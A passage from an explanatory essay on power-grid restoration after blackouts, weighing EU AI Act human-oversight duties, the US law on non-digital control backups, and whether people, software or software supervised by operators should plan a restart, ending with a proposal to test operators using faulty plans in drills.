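Where the duty does apply, it falls mainly on the company that supplies the system. Another article of the Act requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither provision specifies how many hours operators must practise without the AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. A warning about automation bias won't do much to prevent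 over-reliance when one operator is watching two regions on a night shift.

Inspectors would also struggle to verify that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover it. An inspector can press the stop button and confirm that the software halts in a safe state, but this doesn't check whether someone in the control room can then run the grid.

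### The American law on non-digital backups

The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act originally focused more on old equipment. According to PubKGroup, Senators Angus King and Jim Risch proposed it because Ukraine had restored power by hand, and they called their approach "retro". An early version offered $10 million for a pilot and $1.5 million for a working group to assess the results. The bill in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 115-246* required the national laboratories to evaluate several ways to protect the most critical systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems". The simplest example is a hand-operated switch, which hackers can't reach over a network.

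Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. According to the summary in the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, the pilot is meant to find new kinds of weakness in control systems and evaluate technology and standards to protect those systems. A working group had to develop a national engineering strategy.

The work produced much cybersecurity guidance. A task force described 20 new categories of weakness in industrial control systems, and in 2022 MITRE added three entries drawn from them to its widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, according to Industrial Cyber's *DOE highlights work carried out by SEI ETF*. The task force also designed a reference architecture for control systems in the electricity industry. The strategy also came out in 2022, and ExecutiveGov lists its five pillars as awareness,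 education, development, current infrastructure and future infrastructure.

These results should help people who design and defend control systems, but they include neither a manual backup that a utility could install nor a crew trained to use one. The original interest in hand-operated equipment seems to have mostly disappeared during the pilot. This may be partly because the bill listed non-digital controls as only one of several options, and the others suited laboratories and equipment makers better.

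### Should people restart the grid, or machines?

These proposals and laws reflect a disagreement about what role people should have in a restart. One view is that they must be able to do it unaided. The best argument for this view is that whatever caused the blackout may also have disabled the software or made it untrustworthy. After a cyberattack, nobody may know for hours whether the planner's data is genuine. People who can build an island with telephones and paper can start restoring power without waiting to find out.

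Requiring people to be able to restart a grid unaided is expensive and perhaps unrealistic. Spain's operators relied heavily on remote switching, so even today's restarts are far from unaided, and islands built from small plants and batteries will need adjustments faster than anyone can make by hand. Supporters of this standard have to decide which machines people may still rely on.

The opposite view is that restoration should be automatic and that the money should go into sturdier equipment. Software can run thousands of simulated restarts, while operators almost never perform one and eventually retire. Most of the known failures in Spain were in equipment and communications, so spending on tests of black start plants might do more good there than spending the same amount on classes. Planning software is also improving fast, so tests from early 2026 may be a poor guide to what it can do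 in 2030.

In its April 2024 comments to the Department of Energy, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) listed restoration among the tasks AI could automate. It added that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, which would help with a shortage of skilled staff. NERC called its view preliminary and did not propose removing operators. The list is weak evidence that automatic restoration would work, because NERC drew it from public material that included a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated information.

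If several automated planners use the same network model, an error in it can make them all rely on the same faulty plant. A second computer helps if the first one breaks, but to catch a mistake in the data, the company would need a separately built model or a person with other information. Someone also still has to drive out and look at the fallen line.

The third view is that software should plan and people should supervise. NESO describes its prototype controller this way, and the EU's oversight duty rests on roughly the same assumption. The software compares thousands of switching orders, while the operator supplies facts missing from its database. In theory, this is the best combination of the three.

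Human approval works only if the operator can judge the plan. Suppose a planner proposes 200 steps, and four of them would each black out the island. An operator who catches such a step 90 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of catching all four, while one who catches it half the time has a 6 percent chance. The log would show a human approval either way. One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

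An operator who rejects a plan also needs another one. Someone who can't produce it will be under great pressure to approve whatever is on the screen, especially when a nuclear plant needs power. Supervision therefore requires much of the same skill as an unaided restart, and a company that chose it to save on training would have misunderstood what it requires. Supporters of full automation can fairly say that an approver who can't judge the plan only delays the restart and gives people someone to blame if it fails.

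A company can fairly cheaply test how well its operators judge the plans they are asked to approve, by adding faulty plans to simulator drills without warning and counting how many the operators reject. The drills also need sound plans, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
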